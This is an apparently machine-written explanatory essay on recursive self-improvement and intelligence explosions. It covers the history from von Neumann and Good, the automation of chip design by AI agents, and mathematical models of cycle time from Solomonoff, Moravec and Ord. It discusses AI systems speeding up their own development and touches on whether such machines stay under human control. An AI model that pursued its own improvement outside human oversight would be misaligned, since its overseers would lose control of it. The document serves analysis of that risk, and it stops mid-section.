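# Computers that design better computers: what limits the process, what people still do in it, and whether the results stay human-like

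## The idea of computers that design better computers

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system does some or all of the work of making a more capable successor, which then does the same for the next system. The idea is older than the field of AI and originally concerned computers in general, including their hardware. If a computer can design a better computer, the better one should be able to design one better still. The extreme outcome is an intelligence explosion, in which AI's contribution to its own development speeds up progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less.

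For decades, people could only speculate about computers that design better computers. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. They judge that the resulting productivity gains are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, but are probably getting close.

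### From self-reproducing machines to an explosion

Elaborate organisms have descended from very simple ones, but ordinary experience with machines suggests that computers cannot design better computers. A machine tool, for example, is more complicated than the parts it cuts. The mathematician John von Neumann took up this puzzle in a lecture at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He reasoned that a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it and rules for assembling it, so the builder ought always to be the more complicated of the two. By this reasoning, complexity should decrease from one generation to the next.

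Von Neumann used a thought experiment to argue that a machine can build another machine without losing complexity. He imagined a machine floating in a large container among a practically unlimited supply of elementary parts, of perhaps one or two dozen kinds, which it could pick up and join together. He argued that it is possible to describe a machine of this sort that builds a copy of itself. He concluded that machines below a critical size can make only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make machines of equal or greater complexity, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the critical size lay in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate of it and no proper definition of "complication" beyond the rough idea that a complicated thing can do difficult and involved things.

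This does little more than answer an objection in principle. It gives no rate of improvement. It also assumes a supply of parts, which makers of real computers have to manufacture. Von Neumann himself remarked that by making this assumption he had thrown out half of the problem, possibly the more important half.

The statistician I. J. Good shifted attention from building machines to designing them. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the text of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, suggested that once someone had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. His better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person,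 however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

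Good thought someone would probably build this machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, which suggests he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but this doesn't weaken his argument about what would follow. That argument is nearly true by definition, because a machine that is better than people at all thinking is also better at the thinking that design requires. He left open how much better each new design would be, how long it would take, and who or what would build it.

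### Chips, training and three loops

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit, nowadays with billions of switches. Designing a chip means deciding what the circuit will do and where every element goes, and the finished design is a set of computer files. Manufacturing a chip means printing that design onto silicon, layer by layer, in a factory called a fab. Different companies do the two jobs. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the chips that AI runs on, TSMC in Taiwan prints them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the printing machines that TSMC uses. Design is almost entirely thinking, while manufacturing also needs buildings, materials and very specialised equipment, and a new fab takes years to build.

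An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of internal numerical settings. Engineers set these numbers through a training run, a long computation that adjusts them little by little until the model performs well. The largest runs can take three months or more. Compute is the computing power used to train models, run them and carry out experiments on them. More compute lets developers train a more capable model. It also lets them run more copies of a model they already have, which matters a good deal if the copies are doing research.

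There is therefore more than one way for AI to contribute to its own improvement. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops. (Tom Davidson, the first author, is also among the authors of the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the two are not independent voices.)

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and code that developers use to build its successor on chips they already own. The main delay is training a new model, though some improvements to a finished model take much less time.

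In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The same number of factories then makes better chips, AI running on those chips does better research, and the cycle repeats. This loop has a delay of many months, because the factories have to adopt the new technology and then make enough chips to matter.

In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips by building and running more factories, and even mining the raw materials. This loop has the longest delay because a chip factory takes years to build.

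Chip technology and chip production together make up the hardware loop. Davidson and colleagues call their choice of three "natural but somewhat arbitrary", and chip technology itself covers very different kinds of work. A fab can begin printing a new circuit design within weeks, but an improvement to ASML's printing machines affects chips only after ASML has built the new machines and a fab has installed them.

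They expect AI to automate software research first, because that work is entirely digital and the AI companies have full access to records of how their own staff do it. Chip research should come later, because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other firms and because the experiments are physical. Production should come last, since robotics has advanced slowly. Each loop adds to those already running, so even if the software loop is too weak to produce an explosion by itself, the software and chip technology loops together might produce one, or all three might, only later and less suddenly. Good's argument is about design, so it applies reasonably well to software and chip design but not to production.

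### The argument in five premises

The case for an explosion, in any of these versions, rests on five claims.

1. Human engineers and researchers set the pace at which computers improve.
2. Machines can take over a growing share of their work.
3. Better machines do that work better or faster than the machines before them.
4. The gains from each generation outrun the growing difficulty of the next improvement.
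5. No other input, such as compute, data, factory capacity or plain waiting time, holds the process back.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough for a feedback loop, but whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on premise 4. Suppose that each new generation of machines does design work twice as fast as the last. If each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. If it takes three times as much work, it takes 1.5 times as long to arrive, and progress slows down even though the machines are better than ever.

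Premise 5 matters for a different reason. If a new computer takes two years, one for design and one for manufacture, machines that did the design instantly would halve that time. However clever they became, they could not reduce it further unless they also found a way to speed up manufacture.

Chan and colleagues list four "frictions" that work against an explosion, and these fit the premises closely. Diminishing returns to research bear on premise 4. Limits on compute and data, and slow processes such as training runs, bear on premise 5. Tasks that resist automation bear on premise 2, because a task that only people can do will limit the overall speed once machines have sped up everything around it. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on all four as limited and in places indirect, and they report no direct evidence on slow processes.

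Good's ultraintelligent machine makes premise 2 true because it can do all the design work from the day it exists. The present-day argument relies on a weaker assumption, that machines worse than people at most things can still take over part of the job. A loop can therefore begin well before any machine matches a good engineer.

### Hall's doubt

One appealing argument skips premise 4 by assuming that people will one day build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that such a machine will surely be able to build a slightly better one. Good (1962) came close to this argument when he supposed that, once engineers had a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, they could get "the baby Newton and better" for a small further percentage of the cost.

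In *Self-improving AI*, John Storrs Hall (2007) assumed that humans can, given enough time, create an artificial mind equal to their own, and that this mind could then create another at the same level. He pointed out that this does not imply that either people or the machine can keep improving without limit. There may be a ceiling, and human intelligence may be just below it. Hall observed that chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work at it. Von Neumann's threshold does not establish unlimited improvement either, because a machine that can copy itself shows only that complexity need not fall.

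Hall also separated speed from level of ability. If computers kept improving at their historical rate, the software of the first human-level AI would run a thousand times as fast after ten years and could read a book in a second, but it would still be doing human-level work. This leaves open whether a very fast mind of ordinary ability would improve itself or merely get a lot done.

Hall's historical evidence was a half-century of learning programs that had started well and then stalled. The best-known were AM and Eurisko, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's attempts to get a computer to discover new concepts and, in Eurisko's case, new rules for discovering them. Some researchers had concluded that unlimited self-improvement by a machine is a fallacy, but Hall ultimately disagreed. He argued that although individual scientists have limited memories and eventually die, the scientific community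 has no evident limit on what it can learn, and anyone who can build a human-level machine can build a community of them. He expected any takeoff to be slower than others imagined, because it would take many machines, each at the level of a research scientist.

The historical part of Hall's case has held up poorly. In 2007 he called automatic programming one of the most poorly developed parts of AI and predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but programming turned out to be one of the first things AI does well. His logical point still holds, but it proves less than it may seem to, because an intelligence explosion does not have to be unlimited. Davidson and colleagues assume that physical limits exist and guess, with large uncertainty, that better software alone could multiply the efficiency of AI about a trillionfold before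 reaching them. A limit that high would make little practical difference for a long time, while one just above the human level would matter a great deal, and logic alone is not enough to determine which is real.

### What counts as self-improvement

Computers have long helped to make computers, so the definition of recursive self-improvement has to distinguish it from more ordinary kinds of assistance. Three cases test whether the definition does this.

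A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a chip can carry out. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that it can translate itself. Suppose they add a new method for producing faster programs. The old compiler translates the new code into a second compiler, which applies the new method but runs slowly because the old compiler produced it. When the second compiler translates the same code, it produces a third that applies the new method and also runs fast. The third compiler produces only an exact copy of itself, so the process stops until the programmers have another idea. This is not recursive self-improvement, because people did all the designing and the machine only translated. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann regarded mere self-copying as trivial, something that crystals do, and cared about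 growth in complexity, so this process would probably not have impressed him.

The workstation is a harder case. Engineers use a powerful computer to lay out the circuits of the next processor. That processor goes into a faster workstation, which they use to design the one after it. Chan and colleagues cite better chips powering better chip-design tools as an example of a feedback loop in earlier technology. The definition concerns AI systems, so it covers this loop only when the layout program is itself an AI system. That boundary matters less than the share of the work the machine does. The loop has run for decades without an explosion, as one would expect if people were still doing the part of the work that set the pace.

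In the last case, developers train one model on text that another model has produced. If the new model only learns to imitate the old one, the old one is like von Neumann's machine tool, and there is no particular reason to expect a better successor. But in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked automatically, models generate many attempts at a problem, a test picks out the attempts that work, and training on those can produce a model better than the one that made them. If the better model then generates the training material for the next, the process is a software loop, though only a partial one as long as people choose the problems and write the tests. It is an open question how well the method works in fields where checking is slow or unreliable.

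None of the five premises concerns the way the machines think, so whether progress accelerates is a separate question from whether its products stay human-like. A series of ever more capable systems could go on making recognisably human mistakes and pursuing human goals, or it could drift away from people in one of these respects and stay close in the other. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits, and a theory of the brain to explain part of its behaviour. Other machines would design the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He added that people would probably build the machine in their own image. Hall, who was more confident, argued that if human intelligence has no ceiling of its own, people could in theory come to understand anything a machine understands, given enough time. This would make the machines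 intelligible in principle, but not necessarily human-like.

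## How far chip design has been automated

Engineers have used software to design computers since the 1960s, so chip design is a good test of the first two premises: that human engineers determine how fast computers improve, and that machines can take over a growing share of their work. Software long ago took over most of the drawing and calculating, while people continued to decide what to build and how it should work inside. AI systems have begun to make some of those decisions only in the last year or two.

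### From specification to finished chip

A chip begins as a specification of what it must do, how fast it must run, and how much power and silicon it may use. Architects then choose its internal plan, for example how many instructions a processor should handle at once. People still do most of this work. In 1997, designers passed on such requirements "almost entirely on paper", according to *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Semiconductor Industry Association, 1997), a forecast of the technology that chip makers would need over the next fifteen years.

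Engineers next write code that specifies what each part of the chip stores and computes at every tick of its clock. Before the 1980s, they mostly drew the design gate by gate. A gate is a small group of switches that performs one basic logical operation. Hardware languages such as Verilog, which dates from 1984, let an engineer specify the sum of two numbers without working out which gates would compute it. Logic synthesis programs, which companies began selling in the late 1980s, work out the gates from the code, roughly as a compiler translates software into machine instructions.

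Every gate then needs a position on the silicon and wires to its neighbours. In the early 1970s draughtsmen drew each layer of a chip by hand, at hundreds of times its actual size, and cut it out of red plastic film. Placement and wiring programs spread during the 1980s, although the Semiconductor Industry Association still described layout as semi-automatic in 1997. By then nobody could have done all of the layout by hand. In *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997), the chip designer Charles Seitz showed a one-page plot of a patch of chip a quarter of a millimetre wide, and estimated that plotting the whole chip, 2 centimetres across, at the same scale would take 6,400 pages.

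Before a chip is manufactured, engineers have to verify that the design meets its specification. Simulators took over the calculations from the 1970s onwards, but people kept writing the tests and deciding which cases matter. Verification has become the most expensive part of design. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a paper from Verkor, a company that builds AI for chip design, reports that estimates often put it at more than half of all spending. A single attempt at manufacture can cost tens of millions of dollars, so a chip company can't ship a faulty product and fix it later, as a software company can.

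The finished layout goes to a fab, which takes weeks or months to make the chips. Seitz compared the fab to a photographic printer, who uses the same paper whatever the picture shows.

Software took over the design steps that have a precise input and a result that a program can score, such as the total length of wire. Writing a specification has no precise input, because it starts from what customers might want. Verification is partly automated, since a simulator can run a test but someone has to know the right answer.

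### The productivity gap of the 1990s

By the mid-1990s design tools were falling behind the growth in chip complexity. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that the number of transistors (the switches that make up a chip) on a leading-edge chip was growing by 58% a year, while the number one processor designer could handle was growing by only 21%. People still quote these figures. The estimate is slightly older than that report. William Spencer, who headed the industry's research consortium SEMATECH, gave roughly 60% and 20% in Spencer and Seitz, taking them from a review dated March 1996.

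If the number of transistors on a chip grows 58% a year, it increases almost a hundredfold in ten years, while a designer's output, growing 21% a year, increases less than sevenfold. To keep up, a company would need about 30% more designers every year, or fourteen times as many after a decade. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that teams of more than 250 to 300 people were already becoming inefficient, and its design specialists agreed that a crisis was approaching. The size of the crisis depends heavily on the growth rate assumed for transistors. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, gives the rates in SEMATECH's 1997 warning as 40% for transistors and 20% for designer output, which would require less than a fivefold increase in designers over ten years.

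Kahng's *Design Technology Productivity in the DSM Era* (2001) said that the cost of designing a transistor was rising exponentially relative to the cost of making one. He expected companies to cope by filling chips with memory, which repeats one simple circuit many times, and with logic reused from earlier designs. Japanese colleagues had calculated that memory would cover 94% of a chip by 2014 if design effort stayed level and productivity grew no faster. The ITRS, the international roadmap that followed the American one, supports his worry about cost. Its *2001 Design* (2001) reports that design routinely cost tens of millions of dollars, while the one-off costs of manufacturing were only reaching one million. Design also took months or years, compared with weeks for manufacturing.

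Yet Foster argued that the industry never felt the effects, because companies had begun buying ready-made blocks, such as processor cores and standard interfaces, and designing only what was new around them. In Siemens' *Part 4* (2013), an instalment of his survey results, he reported that newly developed logic's share of the average design had fallen by 34% in five years, while the share of blocks from outside suppliers had risen by 69%. Ready-made verification code from outside had risen by 138% in three years. The earlier figures came from a different research firm's survey, so the comparison is rough. Foster also works for a company that sells design tools.

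Foster's "never felt" is too strong, because the ITRS (2007) still ranked the cost of design as the greatest threat to further progress in chips. But Foster is probably right about the main point. Krishna and colleagues describe today's leading-edge teams as numbering in the hundreds, far fewer than if they had grown fourteenfold every decade. Better tools account for some of this, since they let designers work in code instead of gates. The rest comes from reuse, which is less impressive because an engineer who puts a bought processor core into a new chip gets credit for all the core's transistors without having designed any of them.

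### Decades of assistance without an explosion

Throughout this period, engineers designed each new processor on computers that contained earlier ones, which created a feedback loop. The Semiconductor Industry Association expected higher design productivity to come from better algorithms, better methods and "continuous improvements in computing platforms". A designer whose output grows by 21% a year is getting a great deal of help. This help did not set off runaway improvement, for several reasons.

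The simplest explanation is that the remaining hand work limited the overall speed. If a design takes 1,000 days of work and software does 900 of them instantly, the project still takes 100 days. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Krishna and colleagues give it as their reason for trying to automate the whole process instead of one more stage.

The 100 days did not stay at 100, either. Each generation of chips had more parts that could interfere with one another, so the gains went into larger designs and not into quicker ones. A leading-edge design still takes 18 to 36 months, by Krishna and colleagues' account. (The research effort needed to keep transistors shrinking grew too.)

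A further reason is that a faster computer only shortened the time a placement program took to run. People invented the better programs, and Kahng estimated that a leading idea took up to five to seven years to get from publication into the tools that companies used. Better computers therefore did the same work faster, which satisfies the third premise only in its weaker form.

The first premise also needs some correction, because most of the 58% came from the fabs, which kept finding ways to print smaller transistors. Even if design had been free and instantaneous, chips would have grown only as fast as the fabs allowed. Designers determined how quickly the industry could put its transistors to good use, but how quickly those transistors became available depended on other engineers, who worked on materials and machinery. An AI system that replaced every chip designer would not automate those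 engineers' work.

### Google's placement method and its critics

The older tools followed rules that people had written. Machine learning allows a program to discover its own rules, and the most famous attempt to use it in chip design appeared in *Nature* in June 2021. A team at Google had applied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a score by trial and error, to the placement of macros, the large blocks on a chip. Many macros are memories, and their positions determine how well everything else fits. Engineers usually arranged them by trial and error.

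Google's program divides the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time. Another program then fills in the ordinary gates, and Google's program receives a score for the finished layout, based on estimates of factors such as wire length and crowding. After many attempts, it should choose moves that lead to good scores more often. The Google team reported that in under six hours the method produced layouts at least as good as those of human engineers, and the company used it on its TPUs, the chips it uses to train and run its AI. If the claim is right, this was an early case of AI helping to design the hardware for later AI.

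Jiang, Songhori and colleagues (2021) wrote of "superhuman performance" in *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* and extended the method with a better program for placing the ordinary gates. Their team included Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had led the original work, so this was not independent confirmation.

Independent attempts to reproduce the *Nature* results went badly. The critique *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised) treats the original results as irreproducible and says the resulting controversy slowed the field. It also describes an internal Google study from 2022, known as "Stronger Baselines", which claimed that properly implemented simulated annealing did better. Simulated annealing is a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it, along with a few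 that don't, to avoid getting stuck. The study doesn't settle the matter either, because it used an internal version of Google's code and different test chips and measures from those in *Nature*.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and their colleagues published an addendum to their *Nature* paper in 2024 to clarify its methods and results. In a separate reply that year, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean objected that the outside replication had used far less computing power and had skipped pre-training, in which the program practises on earlier chips before it sees a new one. These objections are reasonable, because a program that learns from experience will do worse with less of it. But outsiders can't easily check Google's claim, because the chips its program practised on are confidential. Both sides could be right, because the method may be useful inside Google and still offer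 other companies no advantage over annealing.

Later research suggests that "superhuman" was premature as a general description. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) treats expert-level placement as a goal not yet reached. It criticises Google's method for learning inefficiently and proposes learning what makes a placement good from experts' layouts, because a simple score leaves out power delivery, electrical effects and other factors that affect quality. At best, Google had improved one step of a long process, and conventional programs could already do that step fairly well.

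### AlphaEvolve and the chips that train it

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, comes closer to a loop because it works on both hardware and software. Gemini language models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the system bases further proposals on the best ones. It can work on any problem for which someone can write such a test.

Google DeepMind's own paper reports that AlphaEvolve, its language-model coding system, rewrote the hardware code of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's AI chip, and removed some unnecessary bits. The circuit is used in matrix multiplication, which takes up most of an AI model's computing time. Google's engineers checked that the circuit still gave correct answers and planned to include the change in a coming chip. According to the paper, the ordinary synthesis tools had independently found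 the same saving at a later design stage, so the chip would have been no worse without AlphaEvolve's change. The result is still useful evidence that a language model can make a valid change to a real AI chip.

The software results were worth more. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a new way of spreading work across Google's data centres saved 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide, and that better methods of matrix multiplication sped up Gemini's training by 1%. Gemini thus helped to shorten its own training, a small example of the software loop. The 1% gain is about one day in a three-month training run. If every later version found another 1%, ten versions would shorten training by about a tenth. That is worthwhile for a company with Google's electricity bill, but far too little to make each generation arrive noticeably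 sooner than the last.

### Agents that design whole processors

Both of these systems worked on a narrow problem that people had already defined. A language-model agent can attempt the whole job because it can read a specification, write code, run the engineers' tools and react to the results. Researchers have tried this mainly on processor cores, the parts of a chip that carry out a program's instructions.

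The first processor cores designed by AI agents were simple. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) presents two small processors. An agent divided each design into components, then wrote and tested them, while engineers guided it, particularly in debugging and synthesis. One of the two is a 32-bit processor similar to RISC-V, a free standard that defines the instructions a processor can execute. It is comparable to the cores students build in university courses, not to commercial processors for computers or phones.

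Three months later, Krishna and colleagues reported that their system, Design Conductor, had gone from a 219-word specification to a finished layout in 12 hours without help. It tested the new processor by comparing every step with a trusted software model of RISC-V. At one point their results differed, and the agent traced the fault to a jump in the program. The processor had already fetched the instructions that came after the jump, and it carried them out instead of discarding them. Krishna and colleagues liken the result to an Intel Celeron laptop processor of 2011. The comparison rests on one small benchmark and makes the new core look better than it is, since the core handles only whole numbers and lacks most of what a laptop needs. It reached 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz in the specification, in a simulated 7-nanometre process that universities use for research. A real 7-nanometre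 process would by itself give a chip a very large advantage over the Celeron.

The most impressive result came from improving an existing processor core. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) started with BOOM, an open-source core that researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere had developed for more than a decade. BOOM is an out-of-order core, which runs instructions as soon as their inputs are ready instead of strictly in sequence. Nearly all fast processors work this way, and it makes them much harder to design. AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI studied detailed records of the core running, proposed changes and rewrote its code, while separate programs that the agents could not alter tested each version.

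In less than a month this process produced a core called BLOOM, which ran a standard set of demanding programs 2.34 times as fast as BOOM. It completed 85% more instructions per clock cycle, ran at a 27% higher clock speed, and used 33% more silicon. Some of the diagnosis was as good as an experienced engineer's. One agent found that requests to main memory were queuing even though the memory had spare capacity. Different parts of the cache were labelling their requests with the same numbers, and the memory handled requests with the same number one at a time. Giving them different numbers cut the delay by 7% to 32%, depending on the program. The ideas came from existing research.

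It is harder to compare BLOOM with commercial processors, because Cui and colleagues measured it against BOOM rather than a commercial product. Earlier versions of BOOM were comparable to low-end mobile cores. The speed-up of 2.34 also applies to a 130-nanometre process, which dates from about 2001. The team used it because confidentiality agreements prevent them from showing agents the details of modern processes. In a commercial 16-nanometre process, the design's slowest signal path was about 14% longer than BOOM's. BOOM runs at 1.02 GHz in that process, so BLOOM would run at about 0.9 GHz, and its overall advantage would shrink to roughly 1.6 times if the gain per tick carried over. Phone processors made in 16-nanometre processes were running at more than 2 GHz in 2016.

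Cui and colleagues describe their system as working without human intervention. It did the proposing, coding and most of the debugging on its own, but the researchers spent many months designing the loop, and their decision to change its goal mattered more than any single idea from the agents. They had first told the system to maximise instructions per clock tick. One design achieved 74% more, but its slowest signal path was 2.5 times as long, which would have made the processor about 30% slower overall. Progress resumed when the researchers changed the goal to minimising elapsed time. People also chose the test programs and helped with a few complicated bugs that appeared only in runs of trillions of instructions.

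A project with a smaller core divided the work in much the same way. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents developed a very basic 32-bit processor and measured it on a reprogrammable chip. They wrote and verified all the hardware code. The human set the goals, approved the work, decided when to stop, and proposed the large steps, such as running several instructions at once and out of order. That core, too, was a research prototype, far from a commercial product.

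These results support the second premise more strongly than anything in the previous forty years, because the agents do work that tools had always left to engineers. The hardware loop isn't closed yet, though, because none of these cores is going into the machines that train the next agents. All four projects concern general-purpose processors, whereas AI runs mostly on specialised chips with a different internal design.

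### What companies automate and what they keep

Companies that design AI chips have reported narrower uses than the research projects have. Nvidia said in 2022 that its H100 chip contained nearly 13,000 instances of arithmetic circuits designed by reinforcement learning. A year later its researchers described language models that answered engineers' questions, wrote scripts for the design tools and summarised bug reports. Google likewise reported that, for the TPU change, AI proposed a circuit and engineers decided whether to trust it.

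Krishna and colleagues at Verkor predict that teams using systems like theirs will finish the most complex designs in 3 to 6 months, and that a team of 100 will explore many designs at once instead of working on one. They have a product to sell, but they are frank about its weaknesses. Their models sometimes treated hardware code as though it ran line by line, like software, and one inferred that fewer lines would make a faster circuit. The specification also had to be extremely precise. When it omitted a target for the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the system sometimes produced a significantly slower processor and had no basis for rejecting it. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects will still have to guide such systems.

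AI laboratories claim to have automated much more of their software work. Anthropic says its Claude models wrote more than four-fifths of the code it published in May 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. In the same article, Joe Spisak, a researcher at Reflection AI, describes giving a model a rough idea for saving computing power. He says the model can increasingly design an experiment, run it on a small scale and return with a plan for the full-sized system, while the person acts as a research director.

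The two industries differ partly because mistakes cost more in chip design. A laboratory can test code written by a model the same afternoon and discard it if it fails. A chip company that manufactures a faulty circuit loses tens of millions of dollars and has to have the chip made again, so it has good reason to keep engineers in charge of approval even after agents can do most of the design.

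## How long each generation takes

If machines designed chips, each faster generation of computers would shorten the wait for the next. The best-known calculation of this effect assumes that machines do the research and that each doubling of computing speed takes two years of work at the original speed. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on add up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. On a graph, computing speed rises ever more steeply towards a vertical line at the four-year mark. Mathematicians call this line a vertical asymptote and the moment it marks a singularity.

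Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his warnings about AI, popularized the series in a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. The reasoning goes back at least to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years. He argued that once artificial computer scientists could do as much research as the human ones, research would go twice as fast and the cost would halve every two years.

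Solomonoff's own version is less tidy than the series, because his artificial scientists cost money. He wrote two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, on a scale where the human community alone is 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on artificial scientists. By the first equation, the community grows faster when there is more money or when computing is cheaper. By the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that human scientists alone would double computing power per dollar every four years. Together the equations give:

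dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once the community is large, its growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of its size. Doubling its size therefore makes it grow about four times as fast, and its size would reach infinity after a finite time. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.62 years if R is 1, which means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. With a tenth of the money it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51 years, only about 17 years longer than with the full budget.

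He guessed that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. He did not expect a real infinity because, he wrote, infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped working. He thought the critical part was the steady fall in the cost of computing, which had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

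Both versions assume that each doubling takes the same amount of research work and that the time from one generation of machines to the next can shrink without limit. The first assumption can be relaxed. Ideas may well get harder to find, so that later doublings take more work (the returns to research, r, measure how much), but there can still be an asymptote. In a toy model from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and reach an asymptote after 8 months. The assumption about time is much harder to relax.

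### Moravec's threshold

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec asked how quickly computers must improve for their calculated speed to become infinite in a finite time. Such a point is called a singularity, a word that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised for a future in which machines improve ever faster. Moravec first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people do the research at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as it has in the chip industry. If computers do the research at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is a singularity.

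He then admitted that this was too optimistic, because much new knowledge replaces older knowledge instead of adding to it. If the speed of computers is proportional to knowledge, progress is exponential and there is no singularity. If total computing power grows as the square of knowledge, perhaps because there are more computers as well as faster ones, there is a singularity again. Moravec had expected everything between these two cases to be tame and was surprised to find the boundary there.

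Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, came closer to locating the boundary between growth that reaches a singularity and growth that doesn't. He took a quantity x that grows at the rate x to the power p. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If p is any larger, x becomes infinite in a finite time, which is one unit when p is 2 and 100 units when p is 1.01. If x instead grows at the slightly faster than proportional rate x(1 + log x), it follows a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. It eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but is still finite at every date. Squaring the factor (1 + log x) brings the singularity back.

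Nobody could measure differences this small in real AI progress. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that measurements of machine intelligence are rough and noisy, so a process near the boundary would be extremely hard to classify. Even perfect measurements over a few years wouldn't show whether a process will ever reach an asymptote, because that depends on its whole future course, and returns can weaken or strengthen later.

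### Progress in steps

All these equations describe improvement as continuous, as though every small discovery instantly made every machine a little better. Ord instead models improvement as a series of steps, and compares it to the howl from a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. Each time the sound travels from the speaker to the microphone, the speaker plays it back louder. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, which is so brief that a continuous equation describes the howl well enough. But the steps in AI development can take months or years.

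Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time. He borrows the term from the study of populations, where it can mean the average age of parents when their children are born. His main result, which he calls the singularity theorem, is that capability reaches a vertical asymptote if, and only if, two things are true:

- The durations of all the cycles add up to a finite total.
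- The gains in capability from all the cycles add up to infinity.

If the cycles' durations add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date, each with a finite gain, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability never rises by more than that total, however many cycles there are. If the durations have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many cycles finish before a fixed date, and together they raise capability past every finite level.

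The total time is finite only if the cycles get shorter fast enough. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they add up to two years. If instead the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the durations still shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. Ten cycles take 2.9 years, a hundred take 5.2 and a thousand take 7.5.

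With those durations, there is no asymptote even if each cycle multiplies capability by a number that is itself growing explosively. If the durations shrink slightly faster, with the nth cycle taking 1/n^1.01 years, there is an asymptote even if the gains dwindle to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. It would take about 101 years to arrive, so an asymptote doesn't guarantee fast progress. Ord explains the difference by comparing the graph to a staircase, whose steepness is the height of its steps divided by their length. Every step has a finite height, so the staircase can only become infinitely steep if the length of the steps goes to zero.

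This changes what kind of growth to expect. In the equations economists usually apply to an intelligence explosion, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Moravec's double exponential falls in the very narrow gap between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity. In a process with steps, that gap is wide. If a system completes one cycle a year and each cycle adds the square of its current capability, then a capability of 2 grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after four years, 3,263,442. It eventually outgrows any exponential but is finite on every date. Under the matching continuous equation, capability reaches infinity after six months, before the stepped system has finished its first cycle.

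Growth is faster than exponential but has no asymptote whenever the gains rise more than in proportion to capability and the cycle time can't shrink to zero. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the cycle time can shrink to zero, so he treats this as the normal form of explosive growth. He also warns against confusing the generation time with the doubling time. A loop that doubles capability in a one-second cycle has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in a two-second cycle. If the gains increase with every cycle, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the cycle stays the same length, and there is still no asymptote.

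### A floor of six months

In the original series of two years, one year, six months and so on, if no cycle can take less than six months and each still produces one doubling, then every doubling from the third onward takes six months.

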